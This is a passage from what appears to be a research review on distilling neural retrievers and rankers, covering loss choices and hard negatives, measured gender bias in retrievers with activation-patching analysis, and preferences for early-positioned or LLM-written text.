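The KL divergence covers the whole candidate set, so the student also learns how the teacher scores wrong passages relative to each other. Yang and Seo, for example, used sets of 16 passages and a temperature of 3.

With either loss, developers have to choose the candidates, and they often pick hard negatives, which are documents that a model scores highly but that training treats as wrong. For a question about who won a physics prize, a passage about an unsuccessful nominee is more useful for training the student than a passage about tax law. MS MARCO has fewer than two labelled passages per query, so some hard negatives are good answers that nobody labelled.

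Jang and colleagues tested how this choice affects distillation. For each MS MARCO query, they collected the 100 documents that a large embedding model ranked highest and 100 random ones, and scored them all with a cross-encoder, the teacher. They then trained students on eight of the 200 documents for each query, chosen in different ways. The table gives the results for one student model. The second column shows how much of the teacher's score range the eight documents covered. The last two columns show the mean reciprocal rank. A query scores 1 if its first relevant result is ranked first, ½ if it is second and so on, and 0 if it is not in the first ten, and these scores are averaged over all queries.

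| Eight negatives chosen | Share of score range | KL divergence | MarginMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cross-encoder scores | 0.11 | 0.255 | 0.006 |
| Highest embedding-model ranks | 0.20 | 0.276 | 0.150 |
| At random | 0.76 | 0.295 | 0.287 |
| Evenly across the scores | 0.99 | 0.313 | 0.307 |

MarginMSE collapsed on the documents that the teacher scored highest, while KL divergence did only somewhat worse. MarginMSE was the better loss for TAS-B, but there balanced sampling had given it a wide range of margins.

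### Why nearly tied scores teach little

Dubovikov and colleagues worked out why a narrow range of scores causes problems. They used Qwen3-Embedding-8B as the teacher and two much smaller models, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and E5-large-v2, as students. They trained the students on 8,899 queries from SciFact (scientific claims), NFCorpus (medical texts) and FiQA (financial questions). Each query had 32 candidate documents.

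They built the sets in several ways. A keyword set contained one document labelled relevant and the 31 best keyword matches not labelled relevant. A teacher-selected set contained the labelled document and the 31 others that the teacher scored highest. To avoid penalising good answers that nobody had labelled, the researchers left out every document whose score was more than 95% of the labelled document's.

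The median variance of the teacher's scores was 0.0079 in the keyword sets but 0.0003 in the teacher-selected sets, where the scores were nearly tied.

The loss they started with, PairMSE, is like MarginMSE but matches the difference between every two documents in the set. Let σₛ and σₜ be the standard deviations of the student's and the teacher's scores in a set, and ρ the correlation between them. Apart from a constant factor, PairMSE then equals:

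(σₛ − σₜ)² + 2σₛσₜ(1 − ρ)

The first term measures the mismatch in scale, meaning how widely the scores are spread. The second contains the mismatch in shape, meaning how the documents compare with each other, and only the shape affects the ranking.

Suppose the student's scores have a standard deviation of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.5 with the teacher's. The student can lower its loss by shrinking or stretching all its scores, without reordering the documents. The best such rescaling removes 92% of the loss with the variance typical of a teacher-selected set, but only 4% with the variance typical of a keyword set, where the student has to improve its correlation to lower the loss further.

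The Qwen student did roughly this when trained with PairMSE on teacher-selected sets. Its scores shrank to about a third of their original spread, and its rankings barely improved. Dubovikov and colleagues then tried a loss that depends only on the correlation ρ. The table shows how much each loss raised nDCG@10 on the three collections. The untrained students scored about 0.50 and the teacher 0.60.

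| Loss, on teacher-selected sets | Qwen student | E5 student |
|---|---|---|
| PairMSE | +0.006 | +0.023 |
| PairMSE without the scale term | +0.024 | +0.033 |
| Correlation only | +0.030 | +0.037 |
| MarginMSE | +0.017 | – |
| KL divergence, tuned temperature | +0.023 | – |

Removing the scale term alone accounted for about three quarters of the improvement from PairMSE to the correlation loss, which is good evidence for the explanation. The KL divergence also depends on scale. At a temperature of 1, scores of 0.80 and 0.78 become nearly equal shares of 0.505 and 0.495. At 0.025, the teacher temperature that worked best, they become 0.69 and 0.31.

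Dubovikov and colleagues suggest that developers can choose a loss before training by computing the ratio σₛ/σₜ for each query. If the ratio varies widely between queries, as it did on the teacher-selected sets, a loss that ignores scale is likely to work better.

This improvement could reduce fairness, although nobody has tested this. If the teacher scores passages about men 0.01 higher than equally relevant ones about women, the difference is about a tenth of a standard deviation in a typical keyword set and more than half of one in a typical teacher-selected set. PairMSE gives little weight to the relative spacing of scores in nearly tied sets. The correlation loss weights every set equally, so the student learns more from these sets, where a slight preference can decide the order.

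### What the teacher's scores added

Once they had a working loss, the researchers tested whether the student needed the scores at all. They kept the correlation loss but replaced the scores with 1 for the document labelled relevant and 0 for the other 31.

| Who chose the documents | What the student matched | Qwen student | E5 student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Teacher's scores | +0.017 | +0.023 |
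| Keyword search | Plain label | −0.043 | −0.048 |
| Teacher | Teacher's scores | +0.030 | +0.037 |
| Teacher | Plain label | +0.034 | +0.040 |

On the sets the teacher had selected, the label did at least as well as the scores, largely because the selection rule removes any unlabelled document that scores close to or above the labelled one. The labelled document therefore came first in 99.9% of these sets, and the scores mostly repeated the label. The scores still helped the E5 student a little on five collections it had not trained on.

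On the keyword sets, training on the label made both students worse than no training, while training on the teacher's scores helped. Keyword search returns documents of very uneven quality, and the label treats all the wrong ones as equally wrong. Their order mattered. When the researchers shuffled the wrong documents' scores for the Qwen student, its nDCG@10 fell at least 0.05 below the untrained model's. The two keyword-label results and the shuffling test each come from a single training run, but the effects are large compared with the others in the study.

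The researchers also trained the students without human labels, on the 32 documents that the teacher scored highest for each query. Matching the teacher's scores gave gains of 0.025 for Qwen and 0.033 for E5, most of what the students had gained with labels. The researchers then used the teacher's top document as a pseudo-label, treating it as the only right answer and the other 31 as wrong. This gave 65% of the gain from the full scores for Qwen and 79% for E5, even though people had labelled the top document relevant for only 54% of the queries.

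A pseudo-label discards the size of the teacher's preference. If the teacher scores a passage about Einstein 0.81 and an equally good one about Curie 0.80, the first is labelled 1 and the second 0. A teacher that scores passages about men only slightly higher could therefore label mostly those passages as correct wherever good passages about men and women are nearly tied.

These results all come from one teacher, three specialised collections and one rule for selecting negatives. The teacher's scores might add more if the rule allowed more unlabelled documents that score close to the labelled one.

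### A bias in the choice of documents

A teacher seems able to pass on a preference through the documents it selects as well as through its scores. If gender affects the selection, even a student trained on plain labels could learn a gender preference that an audit of the scores alone would miss. Dubovikov and colleagues measured only retrieval quality, so this is an inference, but experiments on other systems show that the choice of negatives can affect groups differently.

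Chen, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Fairly Adaptive Negative Sampling for Recommendations*, studied systems that learn by comparing an item a user clicked on with a random item the user didn't click on, called a negative. A larger group of items supplies more of the negatives, so training lowers its items' scores more often. In a test with horror and science-fiction films, the systems found a smaller share of the horror films that users liked, because horror films served as negatives more often. Giving both groups a fair chance of serving as negatives narrowed the gap but lowered overall recall.

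In *A Light-weight Strategy for Restraining Gender Biases in Neural Rankers*, Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2022) trained cross-encoders with 20 negatives per query and replaced up to 12 of them with the most strongly gendered documents among the keyword search results. The architecture and relevance labels stayed the same. On 1,765 gender-neutral queries, a measure of gender bias based on word counts fell by about a quarter for each of three models. The experiment had no teacher, so it supports only the claim that the choice of negatives can change a ranker's gender bias.

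In both studies, using passages about a group as negatives disadvantaged that group. A teacher that favours passages about men would tend to select more of them as hard negatives, and the student would learn to score them lower. The student could then favour men less than its teacher does, or even favour women.

The rule for leaving out likely good answers could have the opposite effect. Suppose the labelled document scores 0.80, so the cutoff is 0.76. Two equally good unlabelled passages would both score 0.75, but the teacher adds 0.02 to the one about a man. That passage scores 0.77, so the rule removes it from the set. The passage about a woman stays in as a negative, and training pushes its score down. Which effect is larger probably depends on how many passages lie near the cutoff, so we can't predict the direction of the student's bias from the teacher's scores alone.

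An audit should therefore also count how often passages about each group are used as positives, used as negatives, or dropped at the cutoff, and compare these counts with how many passages about each group in the collection match the query. A more direct test would measure gender bias in students trained in the four ways shown in the last table. Comparing students trained to match the same target would show the effect of the teacher's selection, while comparing those trained on the same documents would show the effect of its scores. The existing collections cover science, medicine and finance, so the test would need queries and documents about people.

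### Warnings without measurements

Recent papers on distilled ranking models tend to mention in their ethics sections that bias can carry over, but they don't measure it. The paper by Dubovikov and colleagues is one example. Another is *Querit-Reranker*, in which Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn that teacher scores may carry biases and recommend auditing for them. Part of Querit-Reranker's training uses queries written by a language model and scores from an embedding model, with no human relevance labels. The evaluation covers ranking quality in many languages but not social bias.

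Prabhakar, Pan and Ankisettipalli (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO*, used a language model's judgments of rankings to improve a four-billion-parameter teacher, which then rated rankings produced by a one-billion-parameter student. They warn that their method can inherit "systematic preferences from the judge model". When they compared the judge with human relevance labels on 188 examples, it agreed on 174. The 14 disagreements are too few to show whether the judge made more mistakes about one group than another.

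However, the student did not simply reproduce its teacher's faults. On 11 unfamiliar sets of queries, the teacher ranked documents worse than the untrained student (0.688 against 0.712 on a version of nDCG), mainly because the teacher failed badly on two sets. After learning from this teacher, the student scored 0.767.

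## Do retrievers favour male content, and where in the model does this arise?

People who warn about inherited bias assume that ranking models have social biases for a student model to copy. The evidence is strongest for gender. Even when a query has nothing to do with gender, ranking models' top results tend to contain more male words than female words, and retrievers tend to score the male version of a document higher than the female version. The size of the measured skew depends a lot on the method researchers use.

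### The 2020 audit

Most later work builds on the study by Rekabsaz and Schedl, who compared neural ranking models with BM25. They used seven models to rank MS MARCO passages for 1,765 search queries that do not mention gender. They then counted male words such as "he", "man" and "him" and female words such as "she", "woman" and "her" in the top results.

Their measure, rank bias, is the average presence of male words in the top results minus the average presence of female words. A positive value means the results lean male. In the simpler version, a passage scores 1 for a gender if it contains any of that gender's words and 0 otherwise. Here is an invented ranking of four passages.

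| Rank | Male words | Female words | Rank bias down to this rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | 1.00 |
| 2 | yes | no | 1.00 |
| 3 | no | no | 0.67 |
| 4 | no | yes | 0.25 |

Two of the four passages contain male words and one contains female words, so the rank bias is 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. Reversing the order would put the passage about a woman first but would not change the rank bias. A variant called average rank bias takes the mean of the last column, which is 0.73 here and −0.31 for the reversed list. Both measures also have a word-count version, which uses the logarithm of how often each male or female word occurs instead of whether any occurs.

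For the top ten results, the word-count version gave 0.076 for BM25 and 0.096 for BERT-Base, about a quarter more. Rekabsaz and Schedl made 96 comparisons between a neural model and BM25, using different measures and numbers of results, and the neural model's results favoured men more in all but four. The pattern is consistent, but the comparisons share the same queries and passages, so they are far from independent.

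The neural models only reordered passages that BM25 had already retrieved, and BERT-Base processed the query and passage together, as a cross-encoder does. The audit is therefore better evidence about the kind of model used as a teacher than about retrievers. It did not compare any distilled model with its teacher.

The queries were also selected for having strongly gendered results, so the bias on ordinary queries is probably smaller. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in Information Retrieval Systems* (Seyedsalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2024) describes how Rekabsaz and Schedl sorted queries by how male or female each model's results were, and pooled the top 500 from each of the 14 resulting lists. Crowd workers then picked out the queries that did not mention gender. Twelve of the 14 lists came from neural models, which may have exaggerated the difference between those models and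 BM25.

### How much depends on the measure

Rank bias does not account for how male the collection already is. Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl (2021) dealt with this in *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents* by comparing each ranking with a random ordering of the 200 passages that BM25 ranked highest.

They also changed the measure to neutrality. A passage's neutrality is 1 if it has almost no gendered words or equal numbers of male and female ones, and 0 if it has words of only one gender. A passage with six female words and four male ones scores 0.8. A ranking's score is the sum of the neutrality of its top ten passages, with more weight on the first ranks, divided by the highest such sum that any reordering of the 200 passages could reach.

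The main test used 215 of the 1,765 queries. Two researchers had agreed that gender-skewed results for these queries, such as "how important is a governor?", would be socially harmful. A second test used 30 queries from another benchmark. BERT-Tiny and BERT-Mini are small cross-encoders.

| Ranking | 215 queries | 30 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Top 200 passages in random order | 0.948 | 0.987 |
| BM25 | 0.786 | 0.984 |
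| BERT-Tiny | 0.852 | 0.967 |
| BERT-Mini | 0.854 | 0.974 |

On the 215 queries, all the models ranked gendered passages higher than a random order would. The models therefore amplified bias relative to the collection, although the measure does not show which gender benefits. BM25 did worst, which seems to contradict the 2020 audit. On the 30 queries, BM25 did slightly better than the BERT models, but all the scores were close to the maximum.

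The two studies may both be right. Suppose one top ten has three passages about men, three about women and four neutral ones, giving a rank bias of 0 and an average neutrality of 0.4. Another has one passage about a man and nine neutral ones, giving a rank bias of 0.1 and an average neutrality of 0.9. The second list favours men more and is also more neutral. Neural models could similarly return fewer gendered passages overall but a larger male surplus among them. The studies also used different BERT models, word lists and query sets, so this is only one possible explanation.

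The measures often disagree, even on the same search results. In *On the Characteristics of Ranking-based Gender Bias Measures*, Klasnja, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2022) sorted the 1,765 queries into four equal groups, from most to least biased, once for each measure. The neutrality measure and average rank bias mostly agreed on the extreme groups, but on only about half of the queries in the two middle groups. The scores also changed noticeably when they used only part of the list of gendered words, so results from studies with different lists are hard to compare.

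Word lists can also misjudge a passage. In *Towards Fair Rankings*, Mousavian, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a clinical report in which a nine-year-old boy came with "his mother", who was struggling with "her sons's hair". The male and female words balance, so the passage gets a perfect neutrality score even though it is about a boy. They propose having a language model classify each passage as male, female or neutral. This handles such cases better, but the model may have gender biases of its own, so its labels need checking against human ones.

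### Labels and word embeddings as sources

A ranking model could learn a gender skew from the relevance labels it trains on. In a study of emotional tone in labelled passages, Bigdeli and colleagues used a classifier with about 86% accuracy to sort 51,827 MS MARCO queries by gender. They found 2,222 queries about men and 1,405 about women. A model trained on such data sees more examples of relevant passages about men because people ask about men more often.

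For neutral queries, however, the passages labelled relevant did not favour either gender. When Rekabsaz and colleagues moved the labelled passages to the top of the BERT models' rankings for the 215 queries, the neutrality scores rose by only 0.006, while the gap between the models' rankings and a random order was more than 0.09. If the labels strongly favoured gendered passages, the scores should have fallen. The labels are therefore probably not the main cause of the skew on neutral queries, though a model could still learn from gendered queries to associate certain topics with men.

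Annotators could also add bias, but the evidence for this is limited. Besides the experiment with 50 raters, Krieg and colleagues compared ten women with ten men on two queries and found no significant difference in how they rated stereotypical documents. A sample that small could detect only a very large difference.

There is more evidence that the bias arises in word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words inside a model. Developers usually take these from a model already trained on a large amount of general text, which has its own skew. Seyedsalehi and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues, who found that male pronouns were three times as common as female ones in a standard training corpus and appeared more often with the names of occupations.

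Rekabsaz and Schedl tested how pretrained embeddings affect gender bias in ranking by training neural models with and without them. The models generally favoured male content more when they used the embeddings. This is the closest the early audits come to a causal result, because the collection, queries and model design stayed the same.

Fabris and colleagues (2020), as summarised by Seyedsalehi and colleagues, studied stereotypes instead of the overall lean. They scored each word by how close its embedding lay to words like "she" or "he", averaged the scores over each query and its results, and measured how steeply the results' scores rose with the query's score. A steep slope means that queries about stereotypically female subjects return text full of stereotypically female words. Keyword methods had a low slope, and neural models that relied on word embeddings had a higher one. But the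 measure also uses word embeddings, so the higher slope may partly reflect how these models match texts by similar embeddings.

### The same document in two genders

To test whether a retriever favours male content, researchers need documents that differ only in gender. Counting words in search results cannot distinguish that bias from a preference for good passages that happen to be about men.

*Grep-BiasIR* (Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues, 2022) contains 118 gender-neutral queries on seven subjects, including careers, child care and appearance. Each query comes with one relevant and one non-relevant document, each in male, female and neutral versions, for a total of 708 documents. For the query "how to become ceo", the male version of the relevant document is titled "What enables some men to become CEOs?", and the other versions replace "men" with "women" or "people". If a retriever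 scores the male version higher, the changed words must be the cause.

The set is small and covers only two genders. One author wrote the queries, and two reviewers judged the expected stereotypes. The paper notes that all three are women with a Western background, and that some of the stereotypes may be out of date. The neutral versions also need care because the words that replace gendered ones ("people", "you" or "partner") may also appear in a query.

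### Tracing gender through five retrievers

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (August 2026), Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff used these documents to study five bi-encoders: TAS-B, two retrievers based on the language model DistilBERT, one based on MiniLM and one based on BERT.

Many documents scored almost the same in their neutral, male and female versions. Where the scores differed, the gendered versions tended to score below the neutral one, and the female version below the male one. The female and male differences from neutral were strongly correlated (0.83 to 0.89), so these differences came largely from gendered wording in general.

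The lower scores for both gendered versions may be reasonable, since someone who asks how to become a CEO may well prefer an article about people in general to one about men or women. The gap between the male and female versions is harder to defend.

To find out where in the model these gaps arise, Chen and colleagues used a technique called activation patching:

1. Run the retriever on two versions of a document and store its internal numbers at every stage.
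2. Run it again on the version with the lower score, but at one point in the model substitute the stored numbers from the other version.
3. Measure how far the score moves towards the higher one.

If the score moves a lot, the numbers at that point carry information that helps cause the gap. The researchers calculated the effect as

(s_patched − s_low) / √(1 + (s_high − s_low)²)

where s_low and s_high are the two original scores. A patch that fully closes a gap of 3 has an effect of 3/√10 = 0.95. A patch that fully closes a gap of 0.1 has an effect of only 0.10, so pairs with almost equal scores count for little.

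The gendered words had an effect at the embedding lookup, before the model's first layer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the signal originates there. This fits the earlier evidence on pretrained embeddings, but the result follows largely from the design of the test. The two versions differ only in their gendered words, so any difference has to enter the model through those words. The test cannot show whether the embeddings already contain a preference for men or whether later layers create it from a harmless difference between "men" and "women".

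Some of the retrievers take the document's embedding from a marker at the beginning of the text. In one of these, the gendered words mattered less in later layers and the marker mattered more, which suggests that attention had moved the gender information to the marker. Other retrievers average the vectors for all the words, and in one of those the gender information stayed with the gendered words.

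The researchers then used path patching, which works like activation patching but measures only the effect that one component has through another chosen component. In the retrievers based on DistilBERT, a few attention heads in the last two layers carried most of the signal, and the two strongest were in the final layer. The same heads were involved in the male-female, male-neutral and female-neutral comparisons. BERT had a similar pattern, while in MiniLM the effect was weaker and spread over more heads.

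The researchers replaced the output of these heads with its average over all documents. This reduced the gaps, most of all between male and female versions, which confirms that the heads help cause them. But the largest gaps between gendered and neutral versions remained. In those cases, the neutral word often appeared in the query too. For the query "when is a partner too tall?", a document containing "partner" has an advantage over one containing "husband" because it repeats a word from the query, which has little to do with gender.

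The same heads also gave more attention to words from the query when the document was relevant. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads carry information about both gender and term matching, which is the overlap between query and document words. Since a bi-encoder processes the document without the query, these heads probably pass on the words that best characterise the document, and the match appears only in the dot product. A word like "women" in a title could easily be one of them.

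### Steering, and why gender is hard to separate

Chen and colleagues next tried to change the scores without retraining the models. They averaged the differences between the internal numbers for the male and female versions to get a direction for gender inside the model. They then multiplied this direction by a strength between −5 and 5 and added it to the internal numbers while the retriever processed 100 documents from the set.

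The researchers first added the direction to the embeddings of the gendered words. The gap between male and female versions shrank towards zero whether the strength was positive or negative. If the direction controlled gender, reversing it should have favoured the other gender. The change may instead have distorted the embeddings until the retriever could no longer distinguish the words, and the researchers say it could be acting as noise.

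As expected, adding the direction at the late attention heads with a strength of 5 favoured the female versions, and a strength of −5 favoured the male ones. A developer could in principle pick a strength between these that removes the average gap.

Steering is difficult because the same heads help decide relevance. Suppose gender corresponds to the direction (1, 0) and the topic of a query to (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.6, so each unit of steering along the gender direction also changes the topic score by 0.6. The topic score would stay the same only if the two directions were at right angles. Chen and colleagues did not measure these angles or test whether steering harmed retrieval. A correction that works on average could also make results worse for individual documents, because the gap varies between documents.

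If gender and relevance share the same parts of the teacher, a developer can't remove gender from the teacher's scores before distillation by simply switching off the biased part.

### Distilled models without their teachers

Four of these five retrievers are based on distilled language models, a fact the analysis does not discuss. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT that was trained to match BERT's predictions of missing words. TAS-B starts from DistilBERT and was then trained on other models' scores, so it went through distillation twice. MiniLM was trained to match how a larger language model spreads its attention over the words of a text. BERT is not distilled, although the retriever based on it may have learned from a teacher model's scores during retrieval training.

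The study therefore shows that distilled retrievers can score male versions above female ones. It cannot show whether distillation increased this skew, because it tested neither the teachers nor an undistilled version of the same students. The BERT retriever is larger than the students, so it cannot stand in for the undistilled version.

The strongest heads in the final layer are numbers 3 and 11 in BERT and in all three retrievers based on DistilBERT, which suggests that DistilBERT inherited part of the mechanism from BERT. DistilBERT's developers started it from a copy of half of BERT's layers, so these may be the same heads with the same function. If so, DistilBERT got this part of the mechanism from the copied layers, not from learning to match BERT's outputs. The matching heads also don't show whether the skew grew or shrank.

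Running the paired documents through TAS-B, its teachers and a student trained without the teachers' scores would test whether distillation contributes to any preference for male content in TAS-B. The test would be easy to run because the documents are public and it needs only relevance scores.

### Other groups, and teachers that favour women

These audits compare only men and women. Studies of political bias, such as those by Kulshrestha and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, use different methods, so it is hard to say whether gender bias or political bias is larger.

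Studies of language models that screen résumés cover race as well as gender. These models are not retrievers, but rating a résumé for a job is similar to rating a document for a query, and developers now train rankers on scores from language models.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested thirteen models. Only GPT-3.5-turbo, one of the older ones, favoured men. When it treated the two candidates in a pair differently, it chose the man 1,750 times and the woman 827 times. Ten of the other twelve significantly favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.8 percentage points, and two showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model that favoured white candidates. The study suggests that aligning newer models shifted their preferences on race and gender together.

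A retriever that learns from a recent language model could therefore favour women, at least on questions about jobs. The older audits used models such as BERT, so the male bias they found may not hold for retrievers with newer teachers.

Comparing two groups only with each other can also hide a bias that affects both. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names that signalled gender or race with the same résumés without a name. For one underqualified applicant, a Gemini model rated the nameless résumé higher than the versions for men and women, and higher than those for Black, Hispanic and white applicants. A comparison of men with women would have missed most of this effect. Tests for race, age or dialect bias in retrievers would likewise need a neutral version of each document, like those in Grep-BiasIR.

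## Do retrievers learn to prefer early, short or machine-written text from their training data?

A gender bias is harder to trace to the training data than a preference for early, short or machine-written text, because passages about men and women also differ in topic, length and style. To study these surface preferences, researchers can change where the answers appear in the training documents, or have a language model reword the documents, and train the same retriever on each version. In the experiments that did this, the training data largely determined which texts the retriever came to favour. All of them used ordinary contrastive training rather than distillation, so they don't test whether a student picks up such preferences from its teacher.

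In contrastive training, the retriever scores one relevant document and several others for each query. The loss is −ln q₊, where q₊ is the probability that the softmax assigns to the relevant document. A probability of 0.42 gives a loss of 0.87, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. The loss equals the KL divergence from a teacher that assigns a probability of 1 to the relevant document and 0 to the others. The retriever can lower the loss by using any feature that helps separate relevant documents from the others, even one unrelated to the query.

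### Moving the answer

Retrievers usually do worse when the answer comes late in a document. Most earlier explanations concerned model design, such as how models encode word order. Yu and colleagues instead tested training data as a possible cause. They split English Wikipedia articles into three equal parts and had GPT-4o-mini, a language model, write questions that only one part could answer. Three cross-encoders then scored each part separately against the question. The researchers kept a question only if all three cross-encoders scored the intended part at least 0.3 above both others, which left about 481,000 of 2.9 million questions.

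They drew four training sets from this pool, each with about 41,000 questions and the same range of document lengths. In three of the sets, every answer was in the same part of the document: the beginning, the middle or the end. The fourth had equal numbers of answers in each part. They trained eight language models on each set, for a total of 32 runs. The models ranged from BERT, with 110 million parameters, to a version of TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters and no explicit encoding of word order.

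All eight models came to favour the answer position they were trained on. The effect was large for Qwen3-0.6B on SQuAD-PosQ, which groups questions by where the answer starts. When the answer started in the first 100 characters, nDCG@10 was 0.672 after training on early answers and 0.415 after training on late ones. When it started after the first 500 characters, nDCG@10 was 0.407 after training on early answers and 0.702 after training on late ones.

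The position sensitivity index, which Zeng and colleagues had proposed earlier, reduces such a pattern to one number:

PSI = 1 − (lowest score / highest score)

The scores are the averages for each answer position. For the Qwen model trained on early answers, the index is 1 − 0.407/0.672 = 0.39. It would be 0 for a retriever that did equally well everywhere, but also for one that did equally badly everywhere, so average quality matters too. These are the results on SQuAD-PosQ:

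| Model | Early answers | Middle answers | Late answers | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.281 | 0.371 | 0.533 | 0.136 |
| Longformer-base | 0.304 | 0.236 | 0.331 | 0.143 |
| ModernBERT-base | 0.433 | 0.286 | 0.341 | 0.088 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.348 | 0.166 | 0.335 | 0.082 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.592 | 0.233 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.536 | 0.290 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
| TinyLlama | 0.561 | 0.271 | 0.389 | 0.132 |
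| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.395 | 0.283 | 0.409 | 0.068 |

Every model had its lowest index when trained on balanced data. Across this test and two others with longer documents, the index was 56–87% lower with balanced training than with each model's worst skewed set. A developer who balances an ordinary training set should expect a smaller reduction. Compared with each model's best skewed set, the reduction in the table is 39–76%.

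An article's opening also differs from its end in content, so the models might have learned to favour introductions rather than early positions. Yu and colleagues tested this by rearranging the three parts of the same documents. For ModernBERT-base trained on early answers, average nDCG@10 differed by up to 38 points out of 100 between arrangements, and the position of the answer accounted for 83% of the variation. After balanced training, the scores differed by less than one point. When they removed BERT's encoding of word order before training, the preference for early or late answers disappeared, although the models could still retrieve.

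Training also overrode most of the models' earlier position preferences. Before any retrieval training, removing the last third of a document changed Qwen's embedding about seven times as much as removing the first third. After training on early answers, removing the first third had about nine times the effect of removing the last third. Some earlier preferences survived in the embeddings. GPT-2's similarity scores were still highest for evidence at the very end of a document after training on early answers.

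This is strong evidence that a complete skew in the data produces a matching bias, but it doesn't show what a partial skew does. In real training sets such as MS MARCO, most answers come early but some don't, and none of the four sets had such a mix. A retriever trained on 70% early answers might show a mild or a severe preference for early text, and only a severe one would count as amplification relative to the data. The runs also left out hard negatives, which most retrievers train on.

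### What balanced data costs

In these experiments, balanced training barely lowered average quality on the tests built to measure position bias. On SQuAD-PosQ, five of the eight models scored highest after balanced training, and the other three were within 0.007 of their best scores.

It can appear to lower performance on ordinary benchmarks. Yu and colleagues tested all the retrievers on three such benchmarks and averaged nDCG@10 over the eight models.

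| Benchmark | Trained on early answers | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.491 | 0.357 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.338 | 0.284 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.351 | 0.393 |

In FEVER and HotpotQA, the evidence is mostly near the beginning of the document, so a retriever that favours early text does well on them. The evidence in SciFact is more spread out, and balanced training did better there. If a developer's own documents resemble FEVER's, the preference for early text helps on average and hurts only the minority of queries whose answers appear late in a document. A developer who chooses between models by their benchmark scores would tend to pick the biased one without noticing the bias.

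### Machine-written text

Source bias is a retriever's preference for machine-written text over human-written text of the same meaning. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) named it in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They had language models rewrite every document in two collections, SciFact and NQ320K (a set of Wikipedia pages with search questions). Each rewritten document kept the original's relevance label. When both versions were in the same collection, neural retrievers tended to rank the rewritten one higher.

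TAS-B's preference for machine-written text appeared when it searched the human-written and machine-written versions of SciFact together. When it searched each version separately, it scored 52.7 out of 100 for its first result on the human-written version and 50.7 on the machine-written one, so the machine-written documents were not simply easier to find.

Dai and colleagues tested retrievers that had already finished their training. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, compared retrievers at different stages of training. They searched the mixed collections and computed nDCG twice for each ranking, once counting only human-written documents as correct (H) and once counting only machine-written ones (M). Their measure of source bias is the difference as a percentage of the mean of the two:

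Relative Δ = 100 × (H − M) / ((H + M) / 2)

A positive value means the retriever favours human text, and the scale runs from −200 to 200. The formula printed in the paper divides by the sum of the two scores instead of their mean, which would give values half as large as those in its tables. For example, after training on MS MARCO, Contriever scored 24.0 for human text and 31.0 for machine text on SciFact. The difference of −7.0 is −25.5% of the mean, which matches the table, but −12.7% of the sum.

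Contriever first learns from unlabelled text, so Xion and Nejdl could measure its preference before it saw any relevance labels. The table gives Relative Δ for the first result. For the last two rows, they trained Contriever on the same collection they tested it on.

| Contriever's training | SciFact | NQ320K |
|---|---|---|
| No relevance labels | +19.9 | +17.7 |
| MS MARCO | −25.5 | −22.6 |
| Same collection, human-written | −16.5 | +96.4 |
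| Same collection, machine-written | −57.1 | −49.7 |

The reversal on SciFact comes from only 300 queries. The +19.9 corresponds to about 15 more queries with a human-written document on top, and the −25.5 to about 21 more with a machine-written one, so either difference could be chance. NQ320K shows the same reversal on 7,830 queries, which makes it much more convincing.

The last two rows are the closest to a controlled experiment, because only the wording changed while queries, facts and training settings stayed the same. Xion and Nejdl repeated the comparison with three other retrievers. In all eight combinations of retriever and collection, training on the machine-written version shifted the preference towards machine text, and in seven the retriever then favoured it. Llama 2 rewrote both the training and the test documents, so some of this may be a preference for Llama 2's style in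 particular.

The results for MS MARCO are less uniform than the paper's abstract suggests. After training on it, the retrievers favoured machine text in seven of eight combinations, but in three of the eight they had moved towards human text. One version of AugTriever, a retriever trained on automatically written queries, went from −95.6 to +7.4 on NQ320K. Several of these retrievers also became much worse at retrieval during training, which makes their preferences hard to interpret. Contriever did not have this problem, because Xion and Nejdl used its developers' own MS MARCO version.

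Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, ran a larger version of the MS MARCO test, with three retrievers and 14 sets of queries. They scored each retriever by subtracting the machine-written share of its top five results from the human-written share, with more weight on the first ranks. Scores run from −1 (all machine-written) to 1 (all human-written). On MS MARCO's own test queries, Contriever's score fell from +0.280 to +0.012 after supervised training, and the score of SimCSE, which had also first been trained without labels, fell from +0.384 to −0.053. After supervised training, the results leaned towards machine text in 38 of the 42 combinations of retriever and query set.

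Here too, some retrievers moved the other way. In eight of the 42 combinations, a retriever that had favoured machine text favoured it less after training. On HotpotQA, for example, Contriever went from −0.273 to −0.004. The two studies suggest that training on MS MARCO replaces whatever preference a retriever had with a mild one for machine text, so it doesn't push every retriever in the same direction.

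Length can't explain the preference for machine-written text, although the machine-written documents are usually somewhat shorter and retrievers tend to favour short texts. When Huang and colleagues had a language model make the machine-written passages longer than the human ones, retrievers still preferred the machine-written versions, though the size of the preference changed.

### Is low perplexity the cause?

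A rival explanation is that retrievers favour predictable text, which language models happen to write. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, with lower values for more predictable text. If the model gives each word a probability of 1/20 on average (a geometric mean), the perplexity is 20. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue that source bias is built into retrievers that start from language models, because training to predict words leads them to prefer low-perplexity text. They also derive, for a simplified model, that the training signals for predicting words and for retrieving documents point in similar directions.

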